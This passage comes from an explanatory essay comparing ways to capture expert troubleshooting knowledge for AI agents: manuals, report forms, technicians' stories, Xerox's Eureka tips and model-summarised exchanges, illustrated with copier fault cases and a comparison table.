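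The usable exchanges still offer far more to extract than an ordinary workflow log, which lists activities and times. They contain the pupil's mistake and the expert's full reply, whereas a log of the same session might record only "wrong answer" and "reply sent". Cho and colleagues suggest applying the method to logs of client meetings and to customer-support chats, which other developers have already used to train an assistant.

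The copier technicians' report forms would fall in between. Suppose technicians filed 100 reports for error code E053, and a faulty dicorotron caused the error in 40 of them. Most technicians first tried the parts the manual listed, so 80 reports include a new power supply. Ten reports list only a new dicorotron, because those technicians had heard the story. A model that counted parts would recommend the power supply. A more careful model could infer from those ten reports that a new dicorotron is sometimes enough, which wasn't in the manual. But it couldn't learn how to tell the 40 dicorotron cases from the other 60, because the form has no space for "ran the machine until F066 appeared".

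The toner case would look like a success in the report, which would show faint copies and a new bottle of toner. A model could learn to recommend fresh toner for faint copies, but not to check whether somebody had refilled the bottle, so the same customer might soon have the same problem again.

### Rare faults and reasons

| Method | Rare faults | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Only those its writers foresaw | Seldom given |
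| Report form or workflow log | Present, but hard to recognise | Absent |
| Technicians' stories | The favourite subject | Given, and listeners can ask for more |
| Eureka | Present if somebody writes a tip | Given under "cause" |
| Interviews with experts | Those the expert remembers | Given as the expert understands them |
| Steps written by a model | Usually lost in the summary | Supplied by the model |

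A model that condenses 320 exchanges into eight steps has to focus on what experts do often. One expert's brilliant reply to a very unusual mistake would hardly affect the list. Eureka's tips had the opposite bias, because technicians had no reason to write about faults that everyone could fix. A company that wants an agent to handle exceptions therefore needs something like those tips, even if a model can work out the standard procedure from records.

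The reasons in the model's steps also need checking. In GPT-4o's list, the reason for acknowledging effort is that it helps to maintain "a positive learning environment". That reason isn't in the experts' replies, so it probably came from the model's general knowledge. It is very likely right about tutoring, but a model asked why technicians replace dicorotrons after an E053 might give an equally fluent explanation that is wrong. Somebody who knows the machine would have to catch the error, as Eureka's reviewers did.

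The methods could work together. A log is good for spotting unusual repairs, such as a four-hour visit that ended with one cheap part, and someone could ask the technician about the repair the same day. Orr's reluctant author was happy to describe his discoveries in detail as soon as somebody asked. A language model could ask the questions and draft the tip, and other technicians could check it.

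Recording all the technicians' conversations would be more thorough but might stop them from talking. In Colorado, Xerox gave some teams two-way radios, which they used to discuss faults while working alone and on long drives between customers. The technicians agreed to take part on condition that nobody monitored the channel, and the district manager kept managers off it.
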